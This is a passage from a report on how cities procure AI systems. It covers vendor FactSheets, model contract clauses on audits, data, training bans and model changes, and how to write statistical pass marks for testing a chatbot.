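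Many vendors also build on models from larger companies, such as OpenAI's GPT models, and cannot disclose what data went into those models because the suppliers have not told the vendors.

Trade secrecy and dependence on another firm's model justify some omissions better than others. A company's instructions to its model and its methods for adapting that model may well be valuable secrets, but a competitor learns little from the fact that a chatbot answered 540 of 600 questions correctly. Dependence on another firm's model doesn't explain a missing test result either, because a vendor can try its own chatbot on a few hundred questions and count the mistakes without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT.

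The public registry gives vendors a further incentive to write FactSheets as advertisements. The Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable database, partly so that agencies can find products, and a vendor may expect its entry to be a customer's first impression. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. The FactSheets contain plenty of promotional language, including a promise to "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist told the researchers that how the AI works did not matter, only whether it solved the problem.

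### A form or a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works poorly as an assessment and better as the start of a conversation. On this view, vague answers can be useful because they show a buyer what to ask next. When one vendor wrote that poor outcomes "totally depend on the use case", for example, a city could have described its own use and asked for results on similar cases. Trust can also encourage vendors to be open. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered openly, if imperfectly, because it did not think the city was trying to catch it out.

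TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, goes further and advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, not by whether it allows them to assess the product. The vendor will then disclose more as the relationship grows.

This is a fair account of what the form can do now, but it is risky advice for a buyer. A city that waits for the relationship to develop may not ask its hardest questions until it has signed the contract. Conversations also take staff time that a small city may not have, and spoken answers leave no written record to hold the vendor to. Cities usually limit private contact with bidders during a formal competition to keep it fair, so the dialogue has to happen through written questions.

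A city can adopt the researchers' approach and still set a deadline. It can treat the FactSheet as a first round, send written follow-up questions, and withhold the contract until it has specific answers. The researchers expect cities to need checks besides documents, such as independent audits, pilots and tests.

### Ways to get better answers

Letting vendors answer in confidence is the most direct response to their fear of competitors. The study offers little evidence on whether it works, because the researchers combined the scores for public and restricted FactSheets. A city also cannot promise complete secrecy, because it must follow records law on what to release, and vendors and the public often dispute what counts as a trade secret. A better form would have a confidential part for vendors' methods and model design and a public part for their test results and known weaknesses. This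 would protect most of what the interviewees wanted to keep confidential and still show residents the information that affects them.

The FactSheet now has one text box for the choice of performance measure, its current value and how the customer can monitor it, so a vendor can write a sentence about accuracy and appear to have answered. Separate required boxes for the measure, the result, the number of test cases, the date and the tester would show what is missing. The Coalition's reviewers mostly check whether a FactSheet is complete, and separate boxes would make that check much more useful because staff with no technical training could send back a form with an empty box. Some interviewees also suggested a menu of common underlying models, which would be quicker for vendors and clearer for buyers.

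A required number can still mislead, since a vendor may choose an easy test. The Coalition would also need several sets of fields, because one set would not suit both a license plate reader and a translation tool. A requirement has little force unless somebody can refuse the sale, as the IT director Rebecca did. Kim and Kesari propose that states make a fact sheet a condition of winning and renewing a contract, and require a new one whenever the vendor retrains the model or the agency uses it for something else. A city could write the same conditions into its RFPs.

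Third-party certification would spare each city from judging technical claims. Agencies already rely on it for security, for example through SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor describes how a company protects its customers' data. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, no comparable scheme exists for bias or model behavior. They asked interviewees about a Coalition badge with levels that depend on the quality of a vendor's FactSheet, but they advise the Coalition not to base certification on FactSheets alone. The scores support this advice, since a badge of that kind would certify the vendor's writing without testing the product.

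State and federal governments are also relying on vendors' own statements. On March 30, 2026, California's governor signed an order giving two state departments 120 days to draw up certification criteria. Vendors that want state contracts would have to "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The order does not cover purchases by cities. For federal agencies, a December 2025 White House procurement memo on biased AI lets vendors evaluate themselves, according to Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). A signed attestation may expose a vendor to penalties if it lies, but it does not give the buyer an independent test result.

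New York counties are trying a more promising approach, which is to rate products for each other. On a web platform called GovAI Trustmark, which has no connection to the Coalition despite its name, county officials score AI tools on a common weighted scale and read other counties' reviews. The platform launched fully in May 2026, according to CAI's *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard*. CAI helped build the platform as a contractor, so its account is not neutral. Customer reviews include information that no vendor would volunteer, such as how often a tool fails on an ordinary working day. However, one county's results may not hold in another with different residents, and a new product will have few reviews.

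Even a rigorous certificate would be better evidence about a company than about how well its product will work in a particular city. A company's security practices are much the same for all its customers, but a chatbot's accuracy depends on each city's rules, languages and documents, and the vendor may change the model a month after the test.

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI, was published on May 23, 2025 by IEEE, a professional association for engineers (IEEE, 2025). It guides the buyer's process and does not certify products. The IEEE Standards Association describes stages for defining the problem, planning, soliciting bids, critically evaluating the competing products (for instance through an impact assessment) and contracting. A city that followed the standard would decide what it needs to know before reading any vendor's claims, which would make vague answers easier to spot.

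The standard is a lot of work for a small purchasing office. One reseller lists it at $172, a small expense compared with the staff time needed to apply its 177 pages to a single purchase. Kim and Kesari suggest that a group of states turn it into model contract clauses, and cities could borrow those. Until that happens, the standard will probably be most useful to large cities and to bodies like the Coalition that write templates for others.

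The last remedy is to make the FactSheet part of the contract. Vendors that joined the GovAI Coalition's registry through an early sign-up form, *General Vendor Information*, pledged to "complete and maintain" a FactSheet for each system they intended to sell to governments, but the form named no penalty for breaking the pledge. If a city attaches the FactSheet to its contract and the vendor promises that it is accurate, a false statement becomes a breach, and the city can demand a remedy. The Coalition's standard Vendor Agreement already contains language to this effect. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* similarly has state agencies assess a vendor's transparency, bias testing and training data during the purchase and use the findings to set contract requirements.

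Attaching a vague FactSheet to a contract achieves little, because a city can't prove that a vendor failed to deliver "high accuracy." Vendors may also give vaguer answers once those answers are binding, since each specific claim is one they could breach. A city should therefore settle the wording before it attaches the form, starting with the figures it cares about most.

### Rewriting one answer

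More than half of the FactSheets in the study contained no results. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer cannot tell from this what kinds of questions the vendor used, how many there were, or who decided which responses were right.

The number of questions alone greatly affects how precisely a test measures a system's accuracy. If the vendor tried 50 questions and the system got 45 right, the usual statistical margin of error puts its true accuracy on similar questions between about 79 and 96 percent. If it got 900 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent.

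Suppose the product is the housing department's chatbot for tenants. An answer that the department could check might read like this (the figures are invented):

> In March 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the chatbot on 600 questions that tenants had sent to two city housing departments, 400 in English and 200 in Spanish. We did not use these questions to build or adjust the chatbot. Two city caseworkers graded every response against the departments' published rules. They marked a response correct only if every date, amount and eligibility rule in it was right, and counted refusals as errors. The chatbot got 540 right (90 percent): 376 in English (94 percent) and 164 in Spanish (82 percent). Of the 60 errors, 21 gave a wrong deadline or payment amount. Buyers can have the questions, responses and grades. We will repeat the test whenever we change the model.

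The overall figure is still 90 percent, but the department now knows that Spanish-speaking tenants would get a wrong response almost one time in five, and English-speaking tenants about one time in seventeen. It also knows that 21 of the 600 responses could have made a tenant miss a deadline or expect the wrong payment. It can ask the vendor to improve the Spanish version, or limit the chatbot to English until the vendor does.

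The department can also verify the claim without knowledge of machine learning. A caseworker can regrade 50 of the responses in an afternoon and compare the results with the vendor's. The department can call the two cities and ask whether their staff did the grading. It can also ask the vendor whether it would be buying the version named in the answer. The answer includes none of the vendor's instructions to the model, training methods or code, so the vendor cannot easily object that answering would help a competitor.

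The vendor may have run several tests and reported the best one, so the department can ask whether it did and get the reply in writing. The tenants in those two cities may also ask different questions from the department's own tenants, so the department has to test the chatbot on questions from its own tenants.

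## Contract terms that let a city inspect and control a system

A FactSheet attached to a contract holds a vendor to what it said before the sale. The city may also want to inspect the system a year later, stop the vendor from training on residents' data, or be told if the vendor replaces the model. The contract needs a separate term for each of these rights, and governments seem to include few such terms.

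### What AI contracts usually contain

The best evidence comes from states, not cities. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these, 77 percent were boilerplate, such as clauses that excuse a party when a disaster prevents it from performing. Transparency provisions, including audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 percent. Cybersecurity provisions made up 3.0 percent, and fairness and accountability provisions, including bias testing, made up 2.4 percent.

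The contracts had 17 or 18 provisions each on average, so the 5.3 percent that were audit clauses come to about 200, or nearly one per contract. One good audit clause may be all a contract needs, but the count does not show how many of these clauses cover the algorithm and how many cover only the vendor's invoices. Only about 90 provisions covered fairness, so more than half of the 215 contracts had no fairness provision.

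Kim and Kesari also used a 2023 collection of 621 state AI contracts from the privacy group EPIC. The median contract was worth about $1 million, and contracts ran seven years on average. States made more than four in five of these purchases through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative program of the national association of state purchasing officials, so a gap in the contract that one state negotiates affects every government that buys under it.

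Kim and Kesari's main example of the harm also comes from a state, Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, software the state had bought to detect unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The contract had no meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits, and neither did the ten-year, $78 million contract for the system's replacement. Better terms might have helped less than Kim and Kesari suggest, because the agency could have checked a sample of accusations against its own files without anyone's permission. But a contract that required testing would at least have made someone check the accusations.

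### Three sets of ready-made terms

A city that wants stronger terms can start from one of three published sets.

Amsterdam began work on its contract clauses in late 2019 with lawyers, purchasing experts, suppliers and developers, according to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. An early draft, the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, came out of a project called "Grip on Algorithms". The later version for all Dutch municipalities is *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*. It covers software that municipalities use to enforce rules, investigate fraud, make decisions about their own staff, or make or prepare decisions that significantly affect residents or businesses. For example, it covers a tool that ranks welfare applications but not a grammar checker.

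The European Commission (2023) based its first model clauses on Amsterdam's. Its current set, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), follows the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. High-risk systems could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that decides who receives benefits. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a light version for other systems and a commentary on how to use both. Public buyers do not have to use any of these clauses and may edit them.

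The GovAI Coalition published its Vendor Agreement in March 2024. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes it as an addendum with ten provisions that an agency attaches to its RFP and then to the contract. The provisions cover performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing, among other topics. A January outline by Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024) also lists explainability, notice, training and ongoing monitoring.

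| Term | GovAI Vendor Agreement | Amsterdam | EU high-risk clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A provision on auditing | Once a year, with access to staff, premises and source code | Once a year or after a substantial modification, with access to staff and premises |
| Documentation | The AI FactSheet, kept up to date | Information on purpose, data and risks on request; technical detail for audits | A full technical file at delivery |
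| Explaining a result | An explanation of how the system generates outputs | The main factors, and what change would alter the result | Optional: the main elements of the decision, and how the system produced the result |
| City data | Left to a separate privacy addendum | City owns it; vendor uses it only for the contract | The same, unless an annex provides otherwise |
| Model changes | An updated FactSheet | System must keep meeting the contract's standards | New assessment and documents after a substantial modification |
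| Incidents | A provision on incident response | Notice of new risks and failed safeguards | Immediate correction, and notice to the buyer |
| Outside suppliers | No listed provision | Names and roles of those who helped develop the system | A description of third-party models and their licenses |

All three sets of clauses attach to a larger agreement. The EU clauses, for example, leave out payment, acceptance and liability for most harms, so a city that signs them without a sound main contract may be able to prove a breach but have little to claim for it.

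### Audit rights and the technical file

The Amsterdam and EU audit rights are nearly identical. The vendor must provide information, make its staff available for interviews and open its premises to the city or an independent auditor. The auditor's report sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A vendor that misses it is automatically in default, so the city can use its legal remedies without sending another warning. The city may also publish the report's conclusions. A US city would have to spell out the consequence of a missed deadline, because automatic default is a concept from European civil law.

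The city pays the auditor, and it also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its work on the audit. Under the EU clauses, the city owes the vendor nothing if the audit uncovers a failure. Under Amsterdam's clauses, the vendor loses the fee only if it has failed on an essential point, but the city never pays it for supplying the technical information itself. Neither set of clauses lets a vendor stop work because of a dispute over the fee.

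Amsterdam's terms handle trade secrets better than the EU set. A vendor that does not want the city to hold its source code can give the code to an independent auditor chosen by the city, if the vendor pays the extra cost. The city must keep other confidential material secret and destroy it after the audit, unless the law or a legal dispute requires otherwise. The EU set has no such procedure, so a vendor worried about its secrets has a fair reason to resist the clause. A city using the EU set could solve this by copying Amsterdam's paragraph.

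Vendors commonly offer a document they already have, such as a SOC 2 report, instead of an inspection. That report can reasonably answer a question about security, but it does not show whether a housing department's chatbot gives Spanish-speaking tenants the wrong deadline. A vendor may also ask for a veto over the auditor or a ban on publishing results. A refusal is the easiest breach to prove, because the city can point to a dated written request that the vendor did not answer and does not need to understand the model.

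The EU clauses are strongest on technical documentation. The documentation must let the city or an outside expert judge whether the system meets the contract. It has to cover what the system optimizes for, how much each parameter matters, where the training data came from and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. It must also include test reports dated and signed by a responsible person. With such documentation, Wisconsin would probably have known how COMPAS used gender before a defendant raised the question in court.

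One sentence in the EU clauses requires the vendor to reduce the system's risks but also lets the vendor judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Mulligan and Bamberger want governments to make this kind of policy choice themselves. A city should change that sentence before signing. It can replace "Supplier" with its own name, or at least require its own approval as well.

Vendors can narrow a documentation duty by promising a "summary" or by linking to a web page that they can rewrite at any time, so the city should ask for dated files. A missing test report is then a clear breach, and so is a file that describes version 4.1 when the city is running version 4.3.

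The EU set also requires the system to keep automatic logs. The vendor must store the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hand them to the city. Real-time access is optional, but a city should include it because logs are the best evidence of compliance with nearly every other term in the contract. When the housing chatbot gives a tenant a wrong deadline, for example, the department can use the logs to find everyone else who received the same answer and write to them.

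### Explaining a result to a resident

Amsterdam's clauses give the most specific definition of an explanation. For an individual case, the city must be able to explain the main factors behind the result and what change in the input would produce a different one. The vendor must supply whatever the city needs to defend the decision against an objection or appeal and to let the affected person check it. For example, a resident whose rent assistance application failed might learn that the software counted a one-time payment as monthly income, and that the application would otherwise have passed.

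The EU clauses make the article on explanations optional. If a city includes it, the vendor must help explain the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it. The vendor must also hand over the technical information needed to show how the system produced a particular output, including source code and datasets, and the city may share this information with the people affected. The article does not cover what change in the input would alter the result, so a city using the EU clauses could add that part of Amsterdam's definition. The GovAI Vendor Agreement requires an explanation of how the system generates outputs, but a vendor could satisfy this with a general account of the model that does not help the resident.

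Vendors usually narrow their duty to explain decisions by describing the software instead of the case. They may also promise effort where the city wants a result. *AI General Terms and Conditions*, a free template from the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, commits a vendor only to "reasonable efforts" to help its customer comply with the AI Act. To prove a breach, a city has to show that the vendor did not try hard enough. Amsterdam's clauses make transparency and explanation obligations of result during the contract, so a vendor that does not deliver the explanation is in breach. After the contract ends, the vendor owes only its best effort, for a reasonable fee, so a city should collect the explanations it needs for pending appeals before it changes vendors.

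Staff can test whether an explanation is true by changing the factor the vendor named, running the case again and seeing whether the result changes. This works well for software that scores applications. It works less well for a chatbot, because the same question can produce different answers and the reasons a language model gives for its answer may not be the real ones. The city would do better to ask for the chatbot's full conversation, the model version and the documents the system searched before answering.

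### City data and the vendor's training

A contract can give a city ownership of its data and still let the vendor train on it. For example, a vendor may readily agree that the city owns everything, then take a license to use the data "to improve our services".

Amsterdam and the EU close this gap by letting the vendor use the city's data only to perform the contract. The limit also covers data that the vendor creates or collects during the work, such as tenants' conversations with a chatbot. On request, the vendor must hand the data over in a common file format that the city picks, or destroy it and prove it. Both sets of terms allow exceptions. Amsterdam lets the parties agree on other uses for data created during the work. The EU set has a blank table in an annex for recording what else the vendor may do with each dataset, and a busy purchasing officer could easily accept the vendor's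 draft of that table without reading it closely.

The GovAI Vendor Agreement leaves privacy terms to a separate document. The Coalition's guide refers agencies to San José's privacy addendum, which requires a vendor that collects personal information to disclose this in plain English, Spanish and Vietnamese. An agency that attaches only the Vendor Agreement may therefore have no rule on training.

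WMATA, Washington's regional transit agency, has one of the strictest bans on training AI with agency data. Its *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* (2026) bars contractors from using the agency's data to "train, enhance, test, validate, update, develop, fine-tune, adapt or improve" any AI model without written permission. The long list of verbs makes it hard for a vendor to argue that fine-tuning is not training. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) cover a different case: when the state adds its own data to a vendor's training data, it keeps ownership of what it added.

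A contract can also settle who owns a customized model. *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, from the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, counts a model that a contractor fine-tunes for the government as custom development. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes custom development as government property under the first draft. A city that pays a vendor to adapt a model to its housing rules could ask for the same, or at least for a promise that the vendor will not sell the adapted model to a landlords' association.

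Vendors usually request exceptions to a training ban for "de-identified", "aggregated" or "usage" data. However, a tenant's account of a dispute with a landlord can identify the tenant even without a name. Breaches of the ban are also unusually hard to detect because training leaves few visible traces, so the city has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the vendor's records of where data went, the settings on the vendor's account with the model supplier and signed certificates of deletion. Even after a file is deleted, a model keeps what it has already learned from it, so a ban on training protects residents far better than a right to deletion afterwards.

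### Model changes, incidents and outside suppliers

A vendor can quickly replace the model behind a product, and the accuracy figures that persuaded the city then no longer describe the system in use. The EU clauses require new documents and a new assessment whenever the vendor makes a "substantial modification" after delivery. They define this narrowly as a change in the system's intended purpose, or a change that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the contract. A vendor that lists monthly updates in its original assessment may never trigger the requirement, and the vendor usually makes the initial judgment about whether a change affects compliance. Amsterdam has no separate rule on updates, but it requires the vendor to keep the system accurate and suitable, whatever changes the vendor makes.

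A city could require the vendor to give written notice, perhaps 30 days before it changes the model or the company that supplies it. The notice would include new results on the test the city used before buying. Vendors will want to limit notice to "material" changes and reserve the right to make security updates without notice. The security exception is sensible if notice follows within a few days. To catch unannounced changes, staff can put the same 50 questions to a chatbot every month and keep the answers. A sudden shift does not prove that the model has changed, since answers vary even when it hasn't, but it gives the city a reason to ask for the version history.

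Incident reporting clauses are vague about what a vendor must report. The GovAI Coalition's guide gives two useful examples of an AI incident: a system that leaks confidential information and one that routinely produces inaccurate outputs. Vendors are much less used to reporting inaccurate outputs than leaks, and will often try to limit the duty to "confirmed security incidents". The EU clauses require the vendor to correct any departure from the contract immediately and to inform the city, but they set no deadline in hours or days for informing it. Amsterdam's wording is broader because it requires the vendor to report new risks as they become known, which would include a fault that first appeared in another city. If the vendor warned Rotterdam in March and Amsterdam only in June, the two emails would be enough to prove a breach.

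California's courts buy separately from the state's executive agencies. Under their *GenAI Contract Provisions*, certain failures related to a contractor's use of generative AI are a material breach if they significantly affect a court's systems or the contract's performance. The court can then end the contract for cause.

All three sets of terms may be weakest on outside suppliers. When a vendor builds its chatbot on another company's model, the city's right to audit covers only the vendor, which cannot let an auditor inspect a model it rents. The EU clauses require the vendor to describe any third-party model it uses and the model's license, so the city at least knows whose terms apply. But no article requires the vendor to impose the city's terms on that supplier.

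A proposed federal clause goes further, with duties that "flow down" the supply chain. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the government's main contractor would have to pass specific obligations to four kinds of supplier, each with its own companion clause. That may be too elaborate for a city, which could instead require the vendor to name every company that handles city data, accept responsibility for what those companies do with it, and promise that none of their terms override the city's contract.

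Vendors tend to import the model supplier's terms into the city's contract through a web link. The city then agrees to rules that it did not negotiate and that a company it has never dealt with can rewrite. The city's lawyers should strike out such links or have the contract state that the linked terms apply as they stood on the day of signing. If the vendor promised that nobody would train on city data, but its account with the model supplier permits training, the contract between those two companies is the evidence of the breach, so the city should reserve the right to see it.

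### When a city can still negotiate

A city has the most bargaining power before it signs. The vendor wants the sale, and in a competitive bid a rival may accept terms the vendor refuses. Kim and Kesari warn that a city largely loses its chance to negotiate once it signs, because reopening core terms is costly and legally complicated. By the time the city tries to reopen them, the department has also trained its staff on the product and moved its records into it.

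A city should therefore publish its contract terms with the RFP, as the GovAI Coalition advises. Bidders can then include the cost of an audit or a technical file in their prices, and the city can compare bids on the same terms. San Francisco's *City's Proposed Agreement Terms*, an attachment to one solicitation, sets a date by which bidders must propose any changes to the city's standard contract in writing. A vendor that first objects to the audit clause after winning the award is too late. San José has a weaker rule that vendors must meet the city's AI requirements when the privacy officer asks, which works best if the officer asks before the award.

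A city regains this power at renewal, but with contracts of the average length in EPIC's data, a state would wait seven years. Few AI products will be much the same after that long. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts, with renewal only for systems that pass new tests. Cities can also negotiate between renewals. When a department wants more licenses, a new feature or a higher spending limit, the vendor wants a signature, and the city can ask for a missing term in return. A subscription bought on a purchasing card doesn't give a city this chance, but Berkeley had it with each amendment that enlarged its service contracts.

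### European contracts ahead of the AI Act

European cities have a further reason to put these duties in contracts, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, have been delayed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who receives benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

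A contract can impose the Act's requirements before the law does. Section B of the EU clauses restates the main ones, on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 9, the vendor must keep the system in line with Section B from delivery until the contract ends. If a city takes delivery of a benefits system in January 2027, the vendor owes the city those duties eleven months before the law imposes them. The city can also apply the same duties to an algorithm that does not count as AI under the Act, such as a fixed formula that scores fraud risk, by listing it.

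This request adds little work for a vendor that plans to sell high-risk systems in Europe after 2027, since it has to do the work anyway. A vendor that was counting on the extra time may refuse the request or charge for it. The contract is also weaker than the law, because only the city can enforce it, no regulator will impose a fine, and the vendor does the required assessment of its own system. A US city could also copy most of Section B, because the duties come from the contract and not from European law.

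### Cost, small vendors and large ones

The most common objection to these terms is the expense. The EU clauses require a vendor to run a risk management system and a quality management system with at least twelve elements, assess the product, and update the paperwork for as long as the contract lasts. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the vendor may not charge extra for this, so it will build the cost into its price. The full set would be excessive for a $400-a-month pilot but is much easier to justify for software that can cut off someone's benefits.

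Small vendors could suffer most, because a large company already employs people to write such documents. A small company that badly needs the sale may also sign everything and be unable to deliver any of it. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from a professional body for privacy specialists, tells vendors to work out which measures they can and cannot "honestly provide" before they negotiate. Cities can help by matching the terms to the risk. Amsterdam limits its clauses to consequential decisions, and the EU offers a light version of its clauses. However, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells argued in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most purchases would fall under the light version of the 2023 set, leaving the stronger clauses for a minority.

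Large vendors present the opposite problem because they can refuse a city's terms. In Berkeley, for example, Flock insisted on its own agreement. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. For an off-the-shelf product, it recommends a gap analysis, in which the city compares the vendor's standard license with its own requirements and marks what is missing. *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology*, from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, is stricter. It calls for binding conditions and for governments to reject or void the contract of any company that cannot meet them.

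A city can reconcile the two positions by accepting most gaps in the contract but refusing to sign without a few terms. These should include a ban on training on the city's data, access to logs and notice of model changes. None of these terms exposes a trade secret, so a vendor's refusal to accept them is useful information about the product. If the contract still doesn't provide explanations of individual results, the city can buy the product for drafting letters and keep it out of decisions about people.

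Even the federal government, which spends nearly $700 billion a year with outside contractors according to Polsky and Doty, has had to bargain over AI contract terms. GSA's first draft of its AI clause drew heavy comment from industry. The revised version applies only when a language model processes government data, and it exempts models embedded in common commercial products, Crowell & Moring reported. Much of the AI in city offices arrives through such products. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of federal contractors, thanked GSA for listening but still complained in August of "overly broad language" that could discourage contractors from using AI.

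### Whether buying together helps

When vendors refuse these terms, the usual advice is for governments to make the same demands together. A shared addendum spares a small vendor from negotiating a different contract with every town, and a large vendor loses more business by refusing it.

There is good evidence that governments share documents. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reports that its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts by August 2025, and that more than 50 were available in an online library. Any agency can search that library through Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* for contracts to copy or buy under. Amsterdam's clauses have spread further. Several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies adopted them, buyers attached them to tenders on the national purchasing platform, and the Commission turned them into a European template.

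There is much less evidence that vendors have changed their terms as a result. A count of shared contracts does not show whether any vendor accepted an audit right it had first refused. The FactSheet is the closest thing to a test of this, and there the pooled demand produced many forms but few test results. In *AI regulation by contract*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Sanchez-Graells argues that public bodies lack the digital skills to govern AI through procurement and may have conflicts of interest, since they want to use the products they are meant to police. Shared clauses do little about the conflict of interest, but they could ease the skills shortage if cities also shared auditors.

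In October 2025 VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, proposed that its members act collectively on AI, with common agreements on security, logging, compliance and explainability, partly to reduce their dependence on a few dominant vendors (VNG, 2025). The proposal also calls on municipalities to invest in staff who can assess AI for themselves.

A US city with few lawyers can probably influence contract terms most effectively through a cooperative contract. If the lead government puts a ban on training and an audit right into the solicitation, every later buyer gets both without negotiating. Cities that plan to use such a contract can send the lead government their required terms before it publishes the solicitation, when adding a clause takes almost no effort.

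## Performance tests and pass marks

A right to inspect a system is of limited use if the contract doesn't specify how well the system has to work. If an auditor lists a chatbot's mistakes, the vendor can reply that every chatbot makes some. The city and the vendor can prevent this dispute by agreeing in advance on a pass mark, the minimum test result the system must achieve.

### Who runs the test

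A city can ask for five kinds of test during a purchase, and they differ mainly in who controls the questions and the results.

| Test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor benchmark | The vendor, before the sale | The vendor, and the buyers it chooses to tell | The vendor picks the cases and can report its best attempt |
| Test on the city's own data | City staff, or the vendor while staff watch | The city, which decides what to share | Staff have to collect and grade the cases |
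| Limited pilot | The department, usually with the vendor's help | Both, though the vendor may hold the logs | Often nobody measures how the old method did over the same period |
| Acceptance test | The city or an independent tester, before the city pays | Both | It is only as good as the pass mark in the contract |
| Repeat test | The city, after a model change or on a fixed date | Both | It happens only if the contract requires it |

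Vendor benchmarks are the cheapest evidence of performance, but a city may not get even those. More than half of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues scored reported no results. A test on the city's own data is usually the best value. Staff can take a few hundred past cases, remove the names, and run them through each finalist's product. They should keep the cases secret until the day of the test, because a vendor that has seen them can tune its product to them.

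A pilot, unlike a test on old cases, shows whether the product helps when employees use it in their everyday work. It costs more and exposes residents to mistakes, so it makes sense to run one only after the product has passed a test on old cases.

With an acceptance test, the city withholds payment until the system passes, and the contract states how many attempts the vendor gets and when the city may cancel. Because vendors paid by subscription may object to this, the city can start the subscription on the day the system passes. The city then tests each new version against the same pass mark. Without an agreed test, arguments about accuracy come after launch, as they did over New York's MyCity chatbot.

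### Writing the pass mark

A complete pass mark specifies the task, the test data, the measure, the threshold, the level of confidence and the subgroups. For the housing department's chatbot, it might read like this (the example is invented):

> The chatbot will answer tenants' questions about repairs and rent assistance. The department will randomly draw 181 of the past year's tenant questions in each of English, Spanish, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and will not show them to the vendor before the test. Two caseworkers will grade each answer against the department's published rules. An answer is wrong if any date, amount or eligibility rule in it is wrong, or if the chatbot refuses to answer. The chatbot passes if it gives at most four wrong answers in each language, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its error rate in that language is below 5 percent. The city will pay nothing until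 the chatbot passes.

The measure deserves the most thought. Without the sentence about refusals, a vendor could pass by making the chatbot decline every hard question. A department might also want a separate, stricter limit for mistakes that could cost a tenant money.

Officials should set the pass mark themselves, because no formula can supply it and it is the kind of policy choice that Mulligan and Bamberger found governments leaving to vendors. Whether a 5 percent error rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often the department's own staff give wrong answers, so it helps to ask the call center the same questions.

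### How many cases are enough

The threshold and the confidence level determine the number of test cases. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is exactly 5 percent. It answers one random question correctly with probability 0.95, and *n* in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1 percent for 58 questions and 4.8 percent for 59. A chatbot with an error rate of 5 percent or more would therefore answer 59 questions without a mistake less than one time in 20. If the city sees no errors on 59 random questions, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent.

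The same calculation with 0.99 gives 299 trials for an error rate below 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so 100 questions without an error show a rate below about 3 percent.

A test that allows no errors is hard on good products. A chatbot with a true error rate of only 1 percent would fail the 59-question test 45 percent of the time. A longer test with a few permitted errors gives the city the same protection and treats the vendor more fairly:

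| Errors allowed | Questions needed to show a rate below 5% | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a chatbot with a true 1% error rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 96% |

Each subgroup needs its own sample. If a city tests 299 questions and only nine are in Vietnamese, nine correct answers are consistent with an error rate in Vietnamese as high as 28 percent. Testing four languages takes four times as many questions, and there is much more reason to allow a few errors. With 59 questions per language and no errors allowed, the chatbot with a 1 percent error rate would pass in all four languages only 9 percent of the time. With 181 questions and four errors allowed per language, it would pass 86 percent of the time. The larger test requires grading 724 answers, perhaps two weeks'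 work for one caseworker, which is reasonable for a $90,000 contract but excessive for a $400-a-month pilot.

The arithmetic depends on staff drawing the questions at random from the kind the chatbot will face. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question about rent deadlines are much closer to one trial than to 59. Repeated attempts also weaken the test, because a chatbot with a 5 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-question test on a single try but a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. The contract should limit the number of attempts, and the city should use new questions each time.

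### Gunshot detection and the two ways to be wrong

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed events from false alarms. Cities have learned this from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. Its microphones pick up loud noises, an algorithm flags the ones that resemble gunshots, and employees of the company, now called SoundThinking, listen to the recordings and decide within about a minute whether to alert the police.

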